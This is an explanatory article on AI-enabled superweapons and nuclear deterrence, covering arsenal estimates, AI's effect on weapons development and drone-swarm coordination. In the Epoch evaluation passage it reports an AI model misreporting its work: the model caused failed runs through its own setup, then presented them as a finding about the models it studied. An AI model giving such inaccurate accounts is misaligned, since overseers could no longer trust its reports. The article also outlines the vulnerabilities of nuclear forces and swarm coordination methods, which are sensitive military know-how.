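# AI-enabled superweapons and nuclear deterrence

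## Nuclear deterrence and the claim that AI could end it

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It has limited conflict between the great powers since the late 1950s. Because of it, even a state with a far larger economy and far better conventional forces does not threaten a nuclear-armed rival's survival. Since 2024, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that advanced AI could remove this limit by giving one state superweapons that could destroy a rival's nuclear forces or make them useless. A superweapon is a weapon or system that would give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals that lack it. Whether these writers are right depends on how deterrence works, where the nuclear missiles are, and what protects them.

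### Deterrence by retaliation

Deterrence works by shaping an adversary's expectations. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that a state holds back because its aim looks too costly or too uncertain, or because the penalty for acting would outweigh the gain. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the penalty. States have had little prospect of stopping a large missile attack, so they threaten to retaliate.

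A promise to retaliate depends on the forces that would survive to carry it out. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. When two rivals both have it, a first strike by either would be suicidal, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it an attacker cannot reach. A few dozen warheads on a submarine that nobody can find are a better deterrent than a thousand at one airfield. Britain relies on something close to the submarine arrangement. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the one British missile submarine at sea at any given time carries about 40 warheads.

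Deterrence still leaves states plenty of room to pressure each other and to go to war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lalwani's co-author, drew on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis when he told 80,000 Hours that the balance of power between nuclear states matters less than the "balance of nerves", meaning who cares more about the outcome and who will run the higher risk of escalation. The US economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's, yet US leverage stops at matters that Moscow considers vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear use. AI could make the United States or China much richer and better armed without removing that limit, which would take a more specific advance.

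### Counterforce and strategic stability

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, and it has long been an ordinary part of military planning. In Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues' *Defense Dossier* (2026), a collection of essays from the American Foreign Policy Council, the former Pentagon official Mark Schneider notes that every US administration has rejected a small arsenal aimed at cities. For decades American planners have instead targeted nuclear forces, command centres, conventional armies and the industry that supplies them. Schneider, who wants a larger US arsenal, cites a 2012 Heritage Foundation estimate that threatening hardened and mobile targets with high confidence would require about 2,700 to 3,000 deployed strategic warheads, roughly twice what he says the United States now has.

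A state might use counterforce attacks only to reduce the damage it suffers in a war already under way. A disarming first strike, also called a "splendid first strike", is instead meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate meaningfully. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that such a strike could start and finish a great-power war within hours, because the attacker could still threaten a nuclear attack on a country that had no nuclear weapons left to use.

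Fear of a disarming strike can do harm even if nobody attempts one. A leader who suspects that the country's missiles may not survive has a reason to fire them early in a crisis and to build more in quieter times. Strategic stability exists when nuclear rivals have little incentive to do either. Schelling worried most about what states do in a crisis, when they are close to using nuclear weapons. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* reports the historian Francis Gavin's view that the United States never really accepted that other states' nuclear weapons should deter it, and that its Cold War war plans reflected a wish to make nuclear war winnable.

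The same *Introduction* explains why non-nuclear technology now worries people who study stability. Planners used to assume that only nuclear weapons could do serious damage to nuclear forces, so any attempt to disarm an opponent would itself start a nuclear war. An attacker with good enough sensors, conventional missiles or cyberweapons might instead expect the victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the attack had badly damaged the victim's arsenal.

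### How nuclear forces survive

The United States, Russia and China each keep nuclear weapons on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, an arrangement known as a triad. Each kind of force survives an attack in a different way, so an attacker has to solve several different problems at once.

Land-based missiles are kept either in silos or on vehicles. A silo is an underground launch tube under a heavy door. Its location is widely known, but Pimpale writes that destroying one takes almost a direct hit, preferably with a nuclear weapon. Silos also have the fastest reaction time of any nuclear force and the communications that are hardest to cut. This makes them the natural candidates for launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. A mobile launcher is a large vehicle that carries and fires a single missile. It is easy to destroy,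 so crews keep attackers from finding it by moving it often and hiding it in tunnels or under netting and bridges. Russia and China both have mobile launchers. The United States does not because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the roads.

Missile submarines are nuclear-powered boats that carry ballistic missiles and can stay submerged for months. Specialists generally regard them as the most survivable nuclear force, particularly the American ones, because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar and most other means of detection. Winter-Levy speaks of as many as 200 warheads on a submarine, but American boats usually carry fewer. Kristensen and Korda estimate four or five warheads on each missile, or 80 to 100 on a boat with 20 missiles. A single submarine that survived an attack could still destroy most of a country's large cities. But a submarine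 in port is a stationary target in a known location, and part of every fleet is always in port. Of the 14 American boats, about two are in long-term maintenance at any time, and one or two more are usually undergoing less extensive work.

Bombers are the most exposed of the three while on the ground. They are kept at a few known airfields and survive by scattering to other bases or taking off before an attack arrives. Their one advantage is that a leader can send them up as a precaution and call them back. Russia spread many of its bombers across additional bases in 2025, the same year that Ukrainian drones damaged several of the aircraft.

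### The arsenals in 2026

The most widely used public count comes from Kristensen and Korda, who estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles, available for use by armed forces, and the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled. About 4,012 were deployed, on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on high alert. The United States and Russia own around 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads.

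| January 2026 estimates | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Total, with retired warheads | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Land-based missile launchers | 400 | 324 | 775 |
| Warheads assigned to them | 800 | 1,092 | 509 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Warheads assigned to them | 1,895 | 928 | 72 |
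| Nuclear bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Warheads assigned to them | 805 | 586 | 20 |

The table leaves out shorter-range "non-strategic" weapons (about 1,794 Russian and about 200 American) and 19 stored Chinese warheads that may belong to missiles not yet in service. The Chinese launcher figure includes 300 launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile, and only about a third of those have a nuclear role. The other 475 launchers are for missiles of intercontinental range, and that is still more than either Russia or the United States has.

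These are estimates, and official information is getting scarcer. New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The following month, the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600, while Kristensen and Korda put it nearer 4,400. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025), a separate running tally by the Federation of American Scientists, has been updated for 2026 and gives the same stockpiles for all three countries. It is not an independent check, because the two counts share authors.

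The three arsenals would pose different problems to an attacker. Just over half of the American stockpile is assigned to submarines, so the United States has the most to lose if submarines become easy to find. Russia uses 272 of its 324 land-based launchers for Topol-M and Yars missiles, which come in both silo and mobile versions, so an attacker would need to find the mobile launchers as well as destroy the silos. China has few warheads at sea. On land it has 132 mobile intercontinental launchers and 320 launchers in a newer class of silo. Kristensen and Korda assign only 150 warheads to those silos, but an attacker would have to hit all of them unless it could tell which were armed.

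China's arsenal is also the one changing fastest. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which suits a country confident it would have time to respond, but this seems to be changing. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields, although no public evidence shows that those missiles carry nuclear warheads. The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even that total would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile.

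### The claim that AI could end deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the claim in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would in effect have billions of automated scientists and engineers. He expected them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To illustrate the value of a technological lead, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimated that the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

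Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports only the conventional half of the argument. Aschenbrenner made the nuclear half separately. He thought it likely that the advantage would be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent", and he named the means:

- Better sensors and analysis would locate the quietest submarines, and mobile launchers too.
- Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into enemy territory to find and sabotage nuclear forces and to "decapitate" them, that is, to cut them off from their leaders.
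- Missile defences would improve, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile on the other side.

He also allowed for inventions that nobody can yet describe, such as a way of switching off nuclear weapons from a distance. A lead of a couple of years would bring "complete dominance", he wrote, and a lead of months might suffice if AI progress became fast enough. He conceded that the limits of science are unknown and that many frictions could slow things down.

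In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, stated the idea more carefully in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which distinguishes two tiers of advantage. Subnuclear dominance would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. A strategic monopoly would let the state cancel those deterrents too, leaving rivals "subject to its will".

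The subnuclear weapons they listed included a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a country's critical infrastructure, "exotic EMP devices" and next-generation drones. (EMP stands for electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy strong enough to disrupt or damage electronics.) The weapons they thought might erode mutual assured destruction were a "transparent ocean" that exposed submarines, AI that could pinpoint every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that took away a rival's ability to strike back. They added a "fog of war machine" that would generate deceptions elaborate enough to confuse an enemy about what was happening. They described all of these as possibilities, using "could" and "might", where Aschenbrenner had written "likely".

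The two accounts also disagree about drones. Hendrycks and colleagues place them in the lower tier, among weapons that leave nuclear deterrence intact, while Aschenbrenner describes them attacking nuclear forces directly. The right tier depends largely on what a drone can reach. The ability to wreck an armoured brigade gives its owner subnuclear dominance at most, but a drone that could reliably reach missile silos, hidden launchers and submarines on patrol would belong in the higher tier.

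In the same month, Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, put a version of the argument to the US Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. His testimony concerned AI at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The first of his five problems was the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon". His example was a "splendid first cyber strike", so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that it would completely disable the enemy's ability to retaliate by cyberattack. He did not extend the example to nuclear retaliation.

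The second problem Mitre raised was slower and in some ways closer to the nuclear question. AI might shift the general contest between "hiders" and "finders", and submarines and mobile launchers depend on staying hidden. On this problem, he thought that states that adopt a military technology well have historically tended to do better than those that reach the breakthrough first. In remarks accompanying the testimony, he also urged the government to look for pathways to a wonder weapon.

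Pimpale's June 2026 article makes the same claim but relies less on superintelligence. He argues that expense, more than any law of physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach, and that a state with a large lead in AI could cut the cost by automating weapons design and engineering. He puts the danger in the mid-2030s.

### Three ways a deterrent could fail

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani and Winter-Levy, who also wrote on the subject for *Foreign Affairs*, describe three ways a state could lose its second-strike capability. They sort these by what would have to happen to that state.

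An attacker could destroy a state's nuclear forces in a splendid first strike, which requires locating every weapon, including the submarines and mobile launchers, and hitting them all before they fire. It could instead paralyse nuclear command and control (the sensors, communications, people and procedures by which a state detects an attack and orders a launch). Even intact missiles would not be launched without a valid order. Finally, the attacker could build missile defences strong enough that the threat of retaliation is no longer credible.

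Most of the proposed superweapons fit one or more of these routes. The transparent ocean and the tracking of mobile launchers serve the first route, interceptors serve the third, and drones or cyberweapons could serve the first or the second, depending on their targets. An attacker could also combine routes. Pimpale observes that the stronger a state's missile defence is, the less thorough its first strike has to be, because interceptors that a full salvo would overwhelm might still stop the few missiles that survived the strike.

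## How AI could speed up weapons research and production

Apart from cyberattacks, every proposed way of defeating a nuclear deterrent needs hardware that no state yet has in sufficient numbers, such as sensors, drones or interceptors. The claim that AI could end deterrence therefore depends on how fast a state can invent new weapons, build them and learn to use them. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress, found that the most expensive American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

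### A century of progress in a decade

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated researchers to fit a century of military progress into a decade, making military science about ten times faster. At that pace, a 20th-century army would have gone from horses and trenches to modern tanks, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles, and then to stealth and precision weapons, with each step taking a couple of years. He thinks a short lead could decide a war because a state two or three years ahead in AI would be 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons. He thinks the coalition had a lead of that size in the 1991 Gulf War.

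*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), applies the tenfold rate to undersea sensing. If AI made the field advance ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 it would reach a level otherwise expected in about 2130. The US Navy is building 12 Columbia-class missile submarines and plans to keep them in service until late this century. Before the last of them made its first deployment, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of their service lives.

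Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. Their example covers only the science. A navy would still have to build the sensors, spread them across an ocean and learn to interpret the readings, and its own procurement might be as slow as the submarine builder's.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, similarly argues that defence planners have relied on their own programmes keeping pace with the science available to their adversaries. Even a modest change to an existing warhead typically takes a decade. If AI sped up that science, a state could discover a weakness in its deterrent long before it could repair it.

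### What AI can shorten at each stage

AI helps weapons research most where answers are easy to check. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos imagine half a dozen mathematicians looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break many codes. The team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Almost all would fail, but the state needs only one success. Generous and colleagues put new methods of identifying undersea vehicles in the same class of problem, which seems too optimistic. Running a detection method on old recordings is easy, but finding out whether it works on a submarine whose crew is trying to hide takes time, ships and a submarine made available for the test.

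In the design stage, engineers turn a principle into drawings, circuits and software. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale regards software as the best-established use of AI and expects electrical design to follow. He is less sure about mechanical design, because current models make frequent mistakes about how physical objects behave. He attributes these mistakes to a lack of training data, since people seldom write down everyday physical reasoning, and expects AI companies to commission more of this data once it becomes valuable. AI can also speed up the simulations that designers use to compare options. Generous and colleagues treat weather as representative of the complex physics behind modern weapons, and cite FourCastNet, a weather model whose developers report that it runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods.

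Testing is harder to speed up, because engineers have to fire real rocket motors, shake real satellites and fly real missiles. Simulations can rule out bad designs beforehand, but only if they are based on good enough real-world measurements to be reliable. Skipping tests saves time but leaves the military unsure what a weapon can do. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports an audit finding that staff cuts had let weapons reach American troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in their effectiveness and survivability. A disarming strike is even harder to test, because no state can rehearse it against a real opponent. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives this as one reason he doubts that AI will ever make such a strike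 reliable.

AI can plan a production line, schedule deliveries and spot defects in parts, but it cannot do the welding or substitute for missing furnaces, machine tools and mines. The military must then field the weapon, supplying units with it and with the spare parts, bases and communications they need to use it. Finally, crews and commanders must learn what the weapon is good for and how it fails. AI tutors and simulators could shorten this training, although crews would still need time with the equipment itself.

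The Pentagon has a fast track for prototypes and early fielding, which is supposed to take five years. GAO found that some programmes had entered it with technology that needed longer to develop. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, put the number at nearly half of 40 programmes, citing the same audit. Better research using AI could help by maturing the technology before a programme starts.

### Why the slowest work sets the pace

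Computer engineers have a rule, Amdahl's law, for the gain from speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a share *p* of the total time, and it becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

Suppose that mental work, such as research, design, analysis and paperwork, takes 40 per cent of a weapons programme's time. If AI made all of it instant, the other 60 per cent would remain, and the programme would run 1.67 times faster (1 ÷ 0.6). A 12-year programme would take just over seven years. If AI made the mental work only ten times faster, the programme would still run 1.56 times faster and take less than eight years. A more intelligent AI could then shorten it by less than another six months.

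The 40 per cent figure is an assumption, and the true share surely varies by weapon. By the same formula, faster thinking alone could produce Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up only if thinking took up at least 90 per cent of a programme's time. That may be true of a cyberweapon, but it is hard to believe of a submarine. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments and report the results.

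Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of physical work is fixed, so it may understate how much AI could speed up a weapons programme. A better design might need fewer tests or use parts that factories already make. The law also applies to only one programme at a time. A state with abundant AI researchers could start dozens at once and have many new weapons in seven years instead of a few in 12, at least until the programmes began to compete for the same test ranges and skilled workers.

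Robot factories would shorten the programme further by speeding up the physical work. Suppose thinking takes 40 per cent of the programme's original time, manufacturing another 40 per cent, and testing and training the remaining 20 per cent. If AI made the thinking instant and robots made manufacturing five times faster, the programme would take 28 per cent of its original time. That is a speed-up of about 3.6, which would cut 12 years to a little over three. Even with faster factories, the speed-up could not exceed five if testing and training took as long as before.

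Robots would have a larger effect on the number of weapons. Aschenbrenner expects them to build more factories, which would build more robots, until the economy grew by tens of per cent a year. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would be almost 14 times larger after a decade, and such a state could afford weapons in numbers no rival could match. But existing factories would have to build the first robots, and each new plant would need power, metals and a site. Pimpale's forecast for the mid-2030s does not depend on this growth, since it assumes no progress in robotics.

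### Whether AI would make weapons much cheaper

In a June 2026 article, Pimpale bases his argument more on cost than on speed. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, and his evidence comes from the financial filings of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share at the two companies | What it mostly buys |
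|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Engineers' pay and analysis, with some propellant, hardware and test facilities |
| Selling, general and administrative | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance and business development |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials and components |

Pimpale regards the first two rows as largely or entirely mental work. Even if AI did all of it for nothing, the companies would still have to pay the cost of revenues in the third row, which is between 31 and 51 per cent of the total. Their products would become two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cost of revenues.

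He answers part of this by arguing that components contain a good deal of hidden mental work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers engineering and qualification tests, and the maker has to recover those costs from a small number of sales. Documentation and staff with security clearances add to the cost of military products. He suggests that an AI system would need clearing only once.

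The argument is weaker for mass-produced weapons than for the star tracker, whose design cost per unit is high because so few customers buy one. A disarming strike would require thousands of satellites and interceptors, so their manufacturer would already be spreading design costs over many units. Materials, machines and assembly would make up more of the total cost, and AI without robots does least to reduce those. The two launch companies sell in small numbers, so their examples probably overstate the savings on a mass-produced weapon.

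The filings also record only money, not time, so they cannot show how long a programme would take. They exclude the costs of nuclear materials, submarines, military bases, the crews who would operate a weapon for decades, and the computing needed to run all those AI engineers. AI alone looks unlikely to cut costs tenfold, but even a twofold or threefold cut would shift the cost-exchange ratio (what one side must spend to cancel each unit of the other side's spending) in favour of whichever side had the better AI.

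### What AI could do by late 2026

AI's record is strongest where a computer can check the work. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that underlies modern particle physics. The written version is 1,147 pages long. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a software project of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. Before AI, either job could have taken a team of specialists years.

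Biology offers a better guide to weapons research because some of the checking has to be done through physical experiments. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2, or 11 per cent, attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests. That success rate is useful when a laboratory can make and test hundreds of candidates, but no state could build hundreds of kinds of missile to find the few that work.

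AI has also produced at least one scientific leap of the size Aschenbrenner has in mind. According to Generous and colleagues, accuracy in predicting the structure of the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved within a few years. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on a large public database of structures that laboratories had already measured. Few comparable records exist for submarine wakes or interceptor tests, and governments keep most of those secret.

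AI models do less well on the messy work that makes up much of a research programme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its own index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers a round held a few weeks earlier, gives more detail on where models fall short. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of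 the runs produced nothing. It then reported the failures as a finding about those models. An engineer who similarly mistook a fault in a missile test for a fault in the missile could send a programme in the wrong direction for a year.

These weaknesses may not last. Epoch dropped one charting task from its tests because AI could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concludes that AI is quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. If AI makes AI research itself faster, AI could go from being a good coder to being a good researcher sooner than past trends suggest.

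How much AI will speed up science as a whole is still uncertain. Pruet and colleagues, who might be expected to favour their employer's product, acknowledge that few measurements exist. They contrast a goal stated by Microsoft's chief executive, 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials within 25, with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow a field down by getting good predictions out of a wrong theory. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they noted that a state with one would try to keep it secret.

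### Getting new weapons into use

Armed forces are often slow to adopt what their scientists develop. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. Generous and colleagues wrote that in late 2025 American weapons laboratories could make little use of the most powerful AI models for many important defence tasks, because they lacked the computers and because policy and procurement moved too slowly. They also thought China's army was working much more closely with China's AI companies. If so, an American lead in AI might turn into a much smaller lead in weapons.

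Reform has been slow as well. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, again puts the average wait for a new American weapon at 12 years and warns that the armed services' latest reforms risk missing their goals. An earlier GAO report from June, also titled *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), gives the example of augmented-reality headgear for soldiers, which the Army had still not delivered in usable form even though ideas were not in short supply. A government that feared for its survival might avoid many of these delays, so peacetime averages are a poor guide to a wartime emergency. But a leader planning a surprise attack in peacetime would have to speed up a vast programme without alarming its target.

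### How much a technological lead is worth

Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison implies that a state whose forces had weapons 20 or 30 years ahead of its rival's would win easily. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet it collapsed, which he attributes to the coalition's guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, found that that explanation did not fit detailed records of the ground war. The US Marines lost fewer of their 1960s-design tanks than the Army lost of its modern M1A1s. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s almost always lost mock battles to a skilled opposing force with simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tank that Iraq's elite Republican Guard used.

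Iraqi mistakes partly explain the difference. The Republican Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. American shells went straight through the sand, and the mounds stood out on the flat desert, so gunners could see where to aim. Iraqi lookouts also failed to report the American advance, so many crews were probably out of their vehicles when the shooting began.

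To separate the effects of technology and skill, Biddle used a computer reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which the Americans had 68 armoured vehicles. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army simulated the battle repeatedly under different conditions.

| Conditions in the simulation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in 1991: full US technology, both Iraqi mistakes | 2 |
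| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but stay behind sand | about 2 |
| Iraqis make neither mistake | almost 50 |
| Both mistakes, US forces without thermal sights | 16 |
| Both mistakes, US forces without thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both mistakes, US forces arrive strung out | more than 25 |

Technology mattered a great deal in these simulations. Without it, the Americans lost 40 vehicles to an enemy making the same blunders. But the best equipment did not protect them against a defender who made neither mistake. Their own skill mattered too. Biddle concluded that advanced weapons make errors much more costly but don't guarantee victory over a competent opponent. In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, Press reached a similar conclusion about one part of the coalition's advantage, calling air power "neither sufficient nor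 necessary" to defeat Iraq.

One desert battle cannot show what a century's technological lead would do, so Biddle's findings offer only limited reassurance to a nuclear-armed state facing a rival with such a lead. That state has an easier task than the Republican Guard, since it needs only part of its force to survive. Its submarine and launcher crews also spend their careers learning to stay hidden. But in the simulations, correcting only one of the Iraqis' two mistakes barely helped them. The wider the technological gap, the fewer mistakes a defender can safely make. A crew that always returned to the same shelter, for example, might reveal its launcher to sensors that its commanders did not know existed.

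## Drone swarms: how they work and what defeats them

Drones are the only proposed superweapon that armies already buy by the million, so there is combat evidence about them. Most of it concerns drones that fly separately. A drone swarm is many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and adapt as a group, and there is no public record of any armed force fighting with a large one.

### Swarms and salvos

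Artem Veselov's *Drone Swarms* (Militarnyi, 2026) defines a swarm as a group of autonomous machines that carry out a common mission with limited human control. News reports use the word for almost any big drone attack, but a hundred drones that take off together and follow pre-programmed routes are a salvo. They come much closer to a swarm if they exchange information in flight, take over the targets of drones that crash, and change their behaviour as a group. Some attacks fall in between, because planners can time separate routes so well that the drones seem to cooperate without communicating.

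Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones finding targets independently are very different from 10,000 working together. A swarm could attack from several directions at once and repair gaps in its own communications network. He thinks the bigger change would be in command. Armies divide into squads, platoons and companies because no officer can give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one, and a swarm would not need those layers.

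### How the members coordinate

A central computer in contact with every drone could plan the most efficient attack, but it would also give the defender a single thing to destroy or jam. Engineers therefore try to let each drone act on what its own sensors detect and what nearby drones transmit. Each drone broadcasts its position and its list of known targets, and its neighbours merge that list with their own and pass it on. This carries the information well beyond the range of any one radio.

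The drones must then divide the targets among themselves. In a bidding method, each drone calculates how easily it could reach a target and broadcasts the figure as a bid, and the drone with the best bid takes the target. In a matching method, every drone collects the same table of distances and solves the same assignment problem, so they all reach the same answer without negotiating. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six methods in simulations, mostly with four robots and ten targets. As more messages were lost, one of the bidding methods stopped reliably producing a complete and stable division of the work, while a matching method stayed stable in every condition tested. Earlier studies of the same bidding method had found duplicate and unassigned tasks, which in an attack would waste drones and leave some targets unharmed.

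To keep formation, each drone has to know where the others are going. *EGO-Swarm* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes flights of small quadcopters that each planned a safe path within a few milliseconds and shared it over an unreliable network. When their position estimates drifted apart, the drones corrected them by spotting one another with onboard cameras. *Fast Swarming of UAVs in GNSS-denied Feature-poor Environments without Explicit Communication* (Horyna, Krátký and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs neither satellite navigation nor messages, because each drone estimates its neighbours' motion from its own sensors. That is enough for flying as a flock, but dividing up targets found in flight is much harder without messages.

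A crashed drone cannot announce that it has crashed. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, solves this by making claims expire. A drone that takes a position keeps renewing its claim, and if the renewals stop, the claim fades:

strength = starting strength × 2^(−*t* ÷ *h*),

where *t* is the time since the last renewal and *h* is the half-life. After about seven half-lives, when less than 1 per cent of the strength is left, the other drones treat the position as free. In simulations at normal difficulty, the swarm rebuilt its formation in 96 to 100 per cent of runs after silently losing half its members. The same controller also worked with 300 drones, although a central planner was faster.

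With a short half-life, the swarm detects losses quickly but may mistake a jammed drone for a dead one and send a second drone to the same target.

Radio traffic also limits a swarm's size. If every drone sends its data separately to every other drone, eight drones need 56 messages per update and 1,000 drones need 999,000. Sending data only to neighbours avoids most of this growth, but information then takes longer to cross the swarm.

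### What onboard AI adds when signals are jammed

Jamming drowns out a drone's control link or satellite navigation signal with radio noise. Onboard AI lets the drone finish its mission anyway. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, and the software tracks it and steers towards it, even if the link fails. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) thought a strike 20 kilometres away, on what looked like a Russian tank, would have been impossible without this software.

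Autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Ukrainian units could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures are consistent, since eight or nine drones with a 15 per cent chance each have about a 75 per cent chance of scoring at least one hit, roughly the same as one drone with autonomous navigation. They come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting good results.

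The same CSIS study found that software could recognise targets from about one kilometre away in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions. Bad weather, fast targets and new camouflage made recognition harder. Over longer distances, a drone can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. Scharre (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that travel up to 600 miles this way.

This technology is neither rare nor expensive. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can find, select and attack a target with no operator. They run on hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. But coordinating such drones as a swarm takes further software and a working network.

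### Combat use and demonstrations

Ukraine has the longest combat record with coordinated drones. *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima, describes attacks using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Typically, one reconnaissance drone and two bombers fly to an area an operator has chosen. The reconnaissance drone maps a route, and the software determines which bomber attacks and when. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that others had flown as many as eight. Three people could run a mission that would otherwise take nine. The largest test by then had involved 25 drones, and at one stage the drones exchanged so much data that they overloaded their network.

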